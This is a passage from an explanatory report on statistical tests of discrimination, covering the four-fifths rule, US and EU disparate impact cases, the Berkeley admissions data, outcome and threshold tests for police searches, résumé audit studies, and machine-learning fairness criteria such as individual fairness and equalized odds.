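To compare two groups of applicants, the test divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error, the amount by which the difference typically varies through chance:

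z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. The ratio and the z value can lead to opposite conclusions.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 10 | 10,000 |
| Hired | 5 and 3 | 5,000 and 4,800 |
| Selection rates | 50% and 30% | 50% and 48% |
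| Impact ratio | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| z | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Probability of so large a gap by chance | 36% | 0.5% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.19 to 1.86 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The small employer fails only the four-fifths rule, and the large one fails only the two-standard-deviation rule. If the small employer decided on each of its 20 applicants by coin toss, it would fail the four-fifths rule about 56% of the time, counting failures against either group.

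At the large employer, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Moving 100 of the 9,800 jobs from one group to the other would make the rates equal. Few practices affect two groups in exactly the same way, so a court that relied on statistical significance alone would find fault with almost every very large employer. Relying on the ratio alone would often lead a court to treat a chance difference as a real one.

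The confidence interval gives both kinds of information. The small employer's data are compatible with almost any ratio, so they don't establish whether a disparity exists. With the same selection rates and 50 applicants from each group, z would reach 2.04. The large employer's interval excludes equality but also any ratio near 0.8.

Watkins and colleagues write that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and that the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test occasionally give conflicting results. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. About 1.3% of the tests on Black officers were positive, more than four times the 0.3% rate for white officers. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, well above the four-fifths threshold, but a federal appeals court held that the statistically significant gap was enough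 to require the city to justify the test.

### Hazelwood and the comparison population

The other case of 1977, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, concerned teachers in a suburb of St Louis, Missouri. The district hired 405 teachers in the two school years from 1972 to 1974, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. The trial court compared the district's teachers with its pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. It said the comparison should be with the Black share of qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, and that share depended on whether the market included the city of St Louis.

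| Comparison population | Black share | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers in St Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |

The city's schools were trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. The district argued that this drew Black teachers away from the suburbs, so a figure that included the city would overstate how many were available to the district. But Justice John Paul Stevens noted in dissent that about a third of the district's newly hired teachers had been living in the city. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which figure was more accurate.

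A significance test doesn't check whether the benchmark is right, and even a small change in the benchmark could alter the result. The shortfall passes two standard deviations once the benchmark exceeds about 6.1%, less than half a percentage point above the county figure.

Courts have used three kinds of comparison population:

- **Local residents** are a reasonable benchmark for jobs that almost anyone could do. For skilled jobs, they include too many people who could not have been hired. Watkins and colleagues note that some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.
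- **Qualified workers** are a better benchmark for skilled jobs, but someone must decide which qualifications count. If Duke Power had compared only people with diplomas, the effect of the diploma requirement would have vanished.
- **Applicants** are the people about whom the employer actually made a decision. They do not include anyone whom the employer's reputation or published requirements put off.

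The problem of missing applicants arose the same year in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds, which together would exclude about 41% of American women but fewer than 1% of men. The state objected that these were national figures, not data on applicants. The Supreme Court accepted them because women who knew they were too short or too light might never have applied.

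### Connecticut v. Teal and the biased step

Many employers select people in stages, and a ratio computed on the final result can hide a disparity at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written examination, then chose among those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
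|---|---|---|---|
| Took the examination | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42%) | 35 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of all candidates | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The examination failed the four-fifths rule, but Black candidates were more likely than white candidates to be promoted overall. The state argued that this "bottom line" should end the case. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that Title VII protects each person's opportunity and that the 22 Black candidates who failed gained nothing from the promotion of 11 others. The dissenting justices replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a process that favours a group cannot also have an adverse impact on it. Their objection has some force, since the plaintiffs could prove harm to individuals only by comparing group averages.

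The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, here 0.68 × 2.49 = 1.70. A process can also fail the four-fifths rule even though every step passes. If each of four steps has a ratio of 0.9, the overall ratio is only 0.66. An auditor therefore needs the ratio for each step as well as the overall ratio. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies normally examine individual steps only when the whole process has an adverse impact, so an employer in Connecticut's position might avoid an investigation but still lose in court.

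### The three steps of a case

In 1989 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. The Court held that this difference did not by itself establish a case, and that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice responsible. It also ruled that an employer need only offer evidence of a business justification, and that plaintiffs must then persuade the court that the justification is inadequate.

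Congress reversed the ruling on the burden of persuasion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. One of the act's stated purposes was to restore "business necessity" and "job related" to the meanings they had before *Wards Cove*. A case now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may challenge the process as a whole.
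2. The employer must show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Suppose a test has an impact ratio of 0.6 but predicts job performance well. The employer will win if nobody can propose a better method. If the plaintiff shows that a structured interview would predict performance equally well at similar cost, with a ratio of 0.85, the employer must adopt it or lose. A low ratio can therefore be lawful, and a ratio above 0.8 can be unlawful if the gap is significant and the practice serves no purpose.

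The statute sets no numerical threshold for the first step and does not define how closely a practice must relate to the job. The Uniform Guidelines set technical standards for validity studies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) as part of a wider federal retreat from the doctrine. Under its reading, aptitude tests and similar requirements would be presumed job related, so even a very low ratio would rarely lead to liability.

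### Ricci v. DeStefano

The oldest objection to disparate impact is that it encourages quotas, because the cheapest way for an employer to avoid a lawsuit is to adjust its decisions until the ratio looks acceptable. The 1991 act banned employers from doing this through separate cutoffs or race-norming. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court restricted when they could do it by discarding the results of a test.

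In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion examinations to firefighters. On the examination for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well on the examinations then sued.

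The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was intentional discrimination unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose a disparate impact case. The low ratios satisfied only the first of the three steps in such a case. The city also needed strong evidence that the examinations were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative, and the Court found neither. The statistics were also less decisive than the ratios suggest, since z for Black and white lieutenant candidates is about 1.9, just short of two standard deviations.

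Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, tried to build the ruling into a metric. When an employer discards a test and promotes nobody, selection rates are equal at zero, so demographic parity holds even though qualified people have lost their promotions. Their Objective Fairness Index subtracts each group's base rate from its selection rate and compares the results. For groups A and B in the earlier hiring example, the differences are 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 and 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12, so the hiring favours B by this measure. It also favours B by Thorndike's ratio, which uses the same two quantities. Both measures require knowing who is qualified, but New Haven had only the scores from the disputed examinations.

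### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination, but no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits apparently neutral practices that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Claimants may use statistics, but the directive does not require them to.

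In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case from the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice considered how large a gap between men and women must be to indicate discrimination. Employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The court said that these figures alone did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the persistent gap was large enough to require justification, but accepted the government's justification.

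## Regression, outcome tests and paired applications, 1957 to 2022

A gap in selection rates may come from how a decision maker treats a group or from differences between the applicants, and the rates alone cannot separate the two. The economist Gary Becker took up the problem in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Economists and statisticians have since used three methods: adjusting for other factors, comparing how well decisions turned out, and sending employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

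### Regression and the choice of what to adjust for

A regression study of pay fits an equation such as Y = a + bG + cX to a firm's records. Y is a person's pay, G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and X stands for other factors, such as education and experience. The coefficient b is the pay gap between women and men with the same X.

The result depends on which factors go into X. Leaving out a factor that legitimately affects decisions can make them look discriminatory. For instance, evasive drivers may be more likely to carry contraband, and officers can see evasiveness but seldom record it. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) points out that if evasiveness is more common in one racial group, a comparison of search rates could suggest bias where there is none.

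Adjusting for the wrong factor in a regression can hide discrimination. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, pays managers $100,000 and clerks $50,000, and has promoted 60 of the men but only 20 of the women to manager. Men earn $80,000 on average and women $60,000. Adjusting for job title reduces this gap to zero, because male and female managers earn the same, as do male and female clerks. If the firm discriminated when it chose its managers, the adjustment hides the effect of that discrimination on pay. Statisticians call this error included-variable bias, and they call the error of leaving out a relevant factor omitted-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) presents a method meant to correct both.

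People disagree about which factors are legitimate. Cody Cook and colleagues, some of them current or former Uber employees, found in 2018 that women who drove for Uber earned 7% less per hour than men. Differences in where people drove, how experienced they were and how fast they drove accounted for the whole gap. The researchers concluded that neither riders nor Uber's algorithm discriminated. *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, accepts the figures but disputes the conclusion. Women had less experience partly because they left the platform sooner, and the researchers did not examine whether harassment by riders had made them leave.

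The direction of the comparison can also affect the result. A UCLA lecture slide describes a 1970s dispute over "reverse regression", in which analysts compared the qualifications of equally paid men and women instead of the pay of equally qualified ones. Suppose men average one standard deviation more than women in both qualifications and pay, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 within each sex. Men then earn half a standard deviation more than equally qualified women, which suggests discrimination against women, but they are also half a standard deviation better qualified than equally paid women, which suggests discrimination against men.

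### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known dispute over adjustment concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The impact ratio is 0.78, and the gap is more than 10 standard deviations. An associate dean worried that someone might sue, so the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the data. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found no trace of the lawsuit that many textbooks say followed.

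Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published their analysis in *Science* in 1975. Each department made its own admissions decisions, and when the three compared men and women within departments, the pattern of bias against women disappeared. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
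|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.4% |

The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.68, yet women did better than men in four of the six departments and only slightly worse in the other two. No department fails the four-fifths rule against women, and department A fails it against men. The pooled ratio is low because most women applied to the more selective departments. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied there. When a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within subgroups, it is called Simpson's paradox.

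Freedman and colleagues removed the effect of department choice by averaging each sex's admission rates across departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, male and female. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied.

Whether adjusting for department is right depends on why women applied where they did. Bickel and his co-authors blamed upbringing and earlier schooling for steering women into crowded fields. If so, the admissions committees were not at fault. But if women avoided some departments because those departments had a reputation for treating women badly, department choice is like job title in the pay example, and adjusting for it hides part of the discrimination.

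The statistician William Kruskal raised another objection in an exchange with Bickel. An unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's home state, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Equal admission rates within a department would then be weak evidence that it treated the sexes equally. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an engineering department. Forty of the men are strong candidates, compared with 80 of the women, because few weaker women dared to apply. If the department admits every strong man and half of the strong women, 40% of each sex gets in, but a strong woman has half the chance of a strong man.

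Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested the six-department figures while allowing for such hidden factors. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, two numbers must add up to no more than 1 for every department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and were admitted, or the same share of female applicants if it is larger. The second is the larger of the two shares who applied there and were rejected. The Berkeley data satisfy this condition easily, so they are compatible with fair committees. But they are also compatible with unfair ones, and Bhadane and colleagues call the question "undecidable".

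That result was almost inevitable, because a department's total can never exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. The highest sum is 0.44, for department C. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female ones. Settling the question would require information on applicants' qualifications, which the published figures don't include.

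### Becker's outcome test

Becker suggested looking at what happens after the decision. If a bank demands more of minority applicants than of white ones, the minority applicants who get loans will be unusually safe borrowers and repay more often. For police searches, a lower success rate suggests bias. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers have probably searched Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

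The test compares the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), across groups. It is attractive because the analyst doesn't need to know what the officer saw or anything about drivers who weren't searched.

The outcome test has a flaw known as infra-marginality. The test is meant to reveal the threshold, the level of suspicion at which an officer decides to search, but the hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give an example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Although the threshold is the same for everyone, 75% of searches of white drivers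 succeed and only 50% of searches of Black drivers do, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black drivers.

John Knowles and colleagues argued in 2001 that the hit rate would equal the search threshold if drivers responded to the risk of a search. Groups that officers searched more would carry less contraband, until every searched driver was equally likely to have it. Critics replied that the argument requires every driver to know their own chance of being searched.

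### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues instead tried to estimate the thresholds directly. In their model, each stopped driver has a probability p of carrying contraband, drawn from a distribution that depends on the driver's race and the police department. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for that race, and finds contraband with probability p. The search rate is the share of drivers whose p is at least t, and the hit rate is the average p among those drivers.

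Search and hit rates alone cannot determine the search threshold t. In one hypothetical case, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both rates suggest discrimination against the first group. Thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second would produce these figures. If risk varies more widely within the second group, thresholds of 30% and 25% would also produce them, and the second group would face the lower threshold.

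Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average risk, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. To make up for this, the threshold test assumes that risk depends on one set of numbers for race, shared across departments, and another for department, shared across races. With four races and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

The team applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

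| Driver's race | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test indicates discrimination against all three minorities, but the estimated search threshold for Asian drivers is close to the one for white drivers. The outcome test and the threshold test gave opposite results in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The lower hit rate for white drivers indicates discrimination against them under the outcome test. The threshold test indicated discrimination against Black drivers, with an estimated search threshold of 6% for them and 9% for white drivers. Under its model, the hit rate was higher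 for Black drivers because more of them were very likely to have contraband. This fits the search records, in which searches based on contraband in plain view were three times as common in stops of Black drivers.

The Raleigh result is plausible, but it depends on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which nobody observes. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proposed a test that needs no such model. It indicates discrimination only if officers search a group more often and find contraband on its members less often. They proved that this conclusion is correct if the proportion of people who belong to a given group steadily rises or falls as risk increases. This condition roughly held in data on lending, law schools, bail and police stops. It fails in the hypothetical case with thresholds of 30% and 25%, where one group's risks are much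 more spread out.

The rule found discrimination against Black people at 33 of 56 California agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, based on 2.8 million stops in 2022. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have found that about a third of the agencies searched white people on less evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches.

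All these studies take the stops as given, so bias in deciding whom to stop can distort the comparison of searches or go undetected. The methods also define discrimination as a difference in thresholds, so an officer who treats race as evidence of guilt but applies the same threshold to everyone would pass the threshold test. Economists call this use of race statistical discrimination, and American law mostly forbids it in searches.

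### Applications that differ only in a name

An experiment can detect both kinds of discrimination, because the researcher controls what the decision maker sees. Early studies sent pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same jobs. But no two people are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. Researchers in Britain had avoided these problems since around 1970 by running correspondence studies, which use written applications instead of actors.

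For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The experiment ran from July 2001 to May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Each advertisement usually received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each pair was randomly assigned a distinctively Black name. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback and applicants with Black names about 15, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did. Better credentials raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names, so the gap was wider among the stronger applicants.

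An auditor can learn almost nothing about a single employer from four résumés, so Kline, Rose and Walters designed the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) to measure individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American firms. At each firm they chose up to 125 entry-level jobs, all in different counties, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but with so many applications the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

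The average conceals large differences between firms. The fifth of firms with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, but a pooled audit would have missed this because men and women had about the same contact rate overall.

Because 108 tests would produce several false alarms by chance, Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of false alarms among the firms they flagged to 5%. They flagged 23 firms for discriminating against Black applicants, and at least 22 of these should be true cases. By the same standard, they flagged only one firm for discriminating against men and none for discriminating against women. The gaps varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website, so screening software probably did not cause the differences between firms.

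### What a name signals

Random assignment shows that the name caused the gap, but employers may infer an applicant's social class, age or religion from a name as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were much more common among one race in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black people but which many respondents did not identify as Black. The experiment therefore measures how employers treat applicants with distinctively Black names, who might fare differently from Black applicants with names like Jerome.

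To check whether employers were reacting to class, they compared callbacks for each name with the average education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship. An address in a wealthier neighbourhood also helped applications with Black names no more than those with white names, although it should have helped them more if employers had read Black names as a sign of poverty. This is reasonable evidence against class as the main explanation, but it is indirect, because the mothers' education may differ from what an employer imagines. Researchers who later swapped names in prompts to language models faced the same ambiguity.

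Correspondence studies also cover only the first step of hiring, and only jobs that strangers can apply for. One study described in *A broader view of discrimination* found that when mostly white firms hired through employees' referrals instead of newspaper advertisements, the probability of hiring a Black worker fell by nearly 75%. Correspondence studies cannot measure this effect because their fictitious applicants know no one at the firm who could refer them.

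### From employers to online platforms

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort proposed using the same kind of experiment on websites. One of their examples was SABRE, a flight booking system built by American Airlines that listed the airline's own flights first. An outsider can test such a system by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done with employers. This helps because outsiders usually cannot inspect the code, which may reveal little anyway without the data it runs on.

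The paper described five audit designs: reading the code, surveying ordinary users about what they see, sending a site repeated automated queries, creating false accounts that differ in one trait, and recruiting many real people to run the tests. False accounts are the closest equivalent of fictitious résumés because the auditor controls the trait that varies. Unlike sending paper résumés, however, creating false accounts may violate a site's terms of service and, under some readings at the time, a federal law against computer hacking.

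## Fairness definitions in computer science, 1996 to 2017

Computer scientists took up fairness about three decades after psychologists did, and at first they didn't use formulas. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and sorted the causes into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine, as when a booking screen has room for only a few flights and travel agents rarely look past the first screen. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not expect. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read. These categories help an investigator decide where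 to look for bias, but they don't define a quantity to measure.

### Searching for discriminatory rules

The first measures came from data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini searched records of past decisions for rules such as "if the applicant lives in this city, reject". They then checked how much worse the outcome became when they added a protected group to the condition. Suppose a lender rejects 25% of all applicants from a city but 75% of the Black applicants from it. The ratio, which they called extended lift, is

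P(rejected | group, city) / P(rejected | city) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

An analyst sets a limit for this ratio and lists every rule whose ratio exceeds it. The method can find discrimination in a single city or type of loan that would not show up in the overall rejection rate.

In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer moved from finding discrimination to preventing it. They measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' selection rates and tried three ways of changing a simple classifier to remove that difference. One was to train a separate model for each group and then balance the two.

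Deleting race and sex from the data often fails to hide them because other data reveal them, a problem called redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues also showed that individuals can fare badly even when demographic parity holds. Suppose the most talented members of one group study engineering, while the most talented members of another study finance. A firm that looks for talent among finance students may select both groups at equal rates and still miss the best people in the first group. A malicious firm could pick unqualified members of a group to build a case against hiring more people from that group.

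Their alternative was individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It requires a distance d(x, y) between every two people x and y, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. The system M assigns each person a probability for each possible decision. It is fair if, for every pair,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

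where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. For a yes-or-no decision, D is just the difference between the two chances of selection. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of a job, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%. A strict cutoff breaks the rule, because people just above and just below it get opposite decisions, so a fair system usually has to decide partly by chance.

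The decision maker can pursue its own goals within these limits. It specifies its loss from each possible decision about each person, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the decision probabilities that minimize the average loss while meeting the condition for every pair.

Individual fairness doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that the widest gap in selection rates it allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. In the hiring example at the start of this report, 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. Suppose the distance d between two people is 0 if both are qualified or both are unqualified, and 1 otherwise. For B to match A, 30% of B's members would have to move a distance of 1,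 so the earthmover distance is 0.3. An employer who hires exactly the qualified people selects 50% of A and 20% of B, which is the widest gap allowed.

The unsolved problem is how to choose d, the distance between two people. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) measures the distance between job applicants as the average of their gaps in education and experience, each divided by the largest gap in the data. If the largest gaps are 8 years of education and 20 years of experience, two applicants with equal experience but 16 and 14 years of education have a d of (0.25 + 0) / 2, or 0.125. Their chances may then differ by up to 12.5 percentage points. That limit would be zero if d counted only experience and 25 points if it counted only education.

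Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying a distance was among the hardest parts of their proposal. They wanted the distance to be public and expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply it. They noted that credit scores and admissions formulas already serve as rough measures of similarity. However, using a test score this way assumes that it measures both groups equally well, the assumption Cleary and Thorndike were arguing about. Asking experts to judge every pair of people takes a lot of work, since 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that judging only a sample of pairs cannot guarantee fairness for all of them.

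A distance that places two groups far apart also gives little protection. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender whose low-credit customers include nearly all members of a minority. The lender could show everyone with low credit a hostile advertisement and drive most of the minority away, while losing few other customers.

### Predicting group membership

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, returned to comparing groups and to the four-fifths rule. They wanted a test that would work even if an employer kept its algorithm secret. They reasoned that if nobody can tell people's group from the other data, no decision based on those data can treat the groups very differently.

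Let p₁ be the majority's selection rate and p₀ the minority's. Someone who knows only the decisions could guess that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. The guess is wrong for a share 1 − p₁ of the majority and a share p₀ of the minority. The average of these two shares is the balanced error rate:

BER = (1 − p₁ + p₀) / 2

Guessing by coin toss gives a BER of 0.5. When the impact ratio p₀/p₁ is exactly 0.8, p₁ is 1.25p₀, so the BER is 1/2 − p₀/8. For the same p₀, a lower ratio gives a lower BER, which means the guess is more accurate. In the hiring example, the rates of 50% and 32% give a BER of 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.5 − 0.32/8 = 0.46.

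To run the test, an auditor trains a model to predict each person's group from the other data and compares the model's balanced error rate (BER) with the threshold. If even the best model has a BER above the threshold, no decision rule based on that data can fail the four-fifths rule at that selection rate. If the BER is below the threshold, some decision rule could fail, although the employer's own rule may not.

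The result depends heavily on the share of people the employer selects. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the theorem to other thresholds and gives the impact ratio as p₀ / (1 − 2 × BER + p₀). Suppose the best model has a BER of 0.47. If the employer selects 32% of the minority (p₀ = 0.32), the ratio cannot fall below 0.32/0.38, or 0.84. If it selects only 10%, the ratio could be as low as 0.10/0.16, or 0.63. Data that reveal very little about group membership can therefore still permit a large adverse impact when the employer selects few people. The test also needs a good model, since a weak one will miss patterns that a better one could use.

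Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing data that fail their test for disparate impact. Their method ranks people on a trait within each group, then gives everyone at the same rank the median of the groups' values at that rank. Applied to test scores, this is close to race-norming. In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 have the same rank within their groups, so both receive 625.

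An analyst can also move the values only part of the way, giving up some fairness to keep more accuracy. The loss of accuracy from full repair varied widely between datasets. Balanced accuracy (1 − BER for predicting the labels) fell from about 74% to 72% on census income data, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, on German credit data.

### Equalized odds and ROC curves

A perfect predictor fails both demographic parity and Feldman's ratio when base rates differ. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds and a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which Cole had described in 1973. A perfect predictor satisfies both of these criteria. The paper's main practical contribution was a method for meeting either one by adjusting an existing model's decisions without retraining it.

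The method uses ROC curves. For each possible threshold, one computes a group's false positive rate and true positive rate and plots them as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The points form the group's ROC curve, and a higher curve means that the score separates qualified from unqualified people more accurately. Suppose two groups' curves include these points:

| Threshold | Group 1: false positives | Group 1: true positives | Group 2: false positives | Group 2: true positives |
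|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 50 | 30% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

A single threshold of 60 selects 80% of the qualified people in group 1 but only 60% in group 2. To satisfy equal opportunity, one draws a horizontal line across the graph and uses the threshold where it crosses each curve. At a true positive rate of 80%, the thresholds are 60 for group 1 and 50 for group 2. The false positive rates still differ, at 20% and 40%.

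Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive and true positive rates, but these groups' ROC curves meet only where the system selects nobody or everybody. The system can match the rates elsewhere by making some decisions at random. A threshold of 60 for group 2 gives a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 60%. A threshold of 50 for group 1 gives 30% and 90%, and rejecting a random third of the people above that threshold lowers the rates to 20% and 60%. The system achieves this equality by making worse decisions about group 1 than it could.

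Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each fairness rule from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
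| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people qualified much less often than white people when one threshold applied to everyone. The profit figures are only illustrative, because default here meant falling behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor predictions from borrowers to the lender, which, unlike them, can pay for better ones. But the method needs a separate threshold for each group, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids for job tests.

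Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on every metric that uses only group, score and label. They constructed two lending situations. In the first, the most accurate score adds or subtracts points for race itself, or for a stand-in such as the language a person speaks at home. In the second, the most accurate score is income, which differs by race and determines who repays. Only the first looks like racial profiling, but the joint distribution of race, score and repayment is identical in both. Because their criterion cannot distinguish the two, they presented it as a way to find possible problems and warned against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

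### Counterfactual fairness

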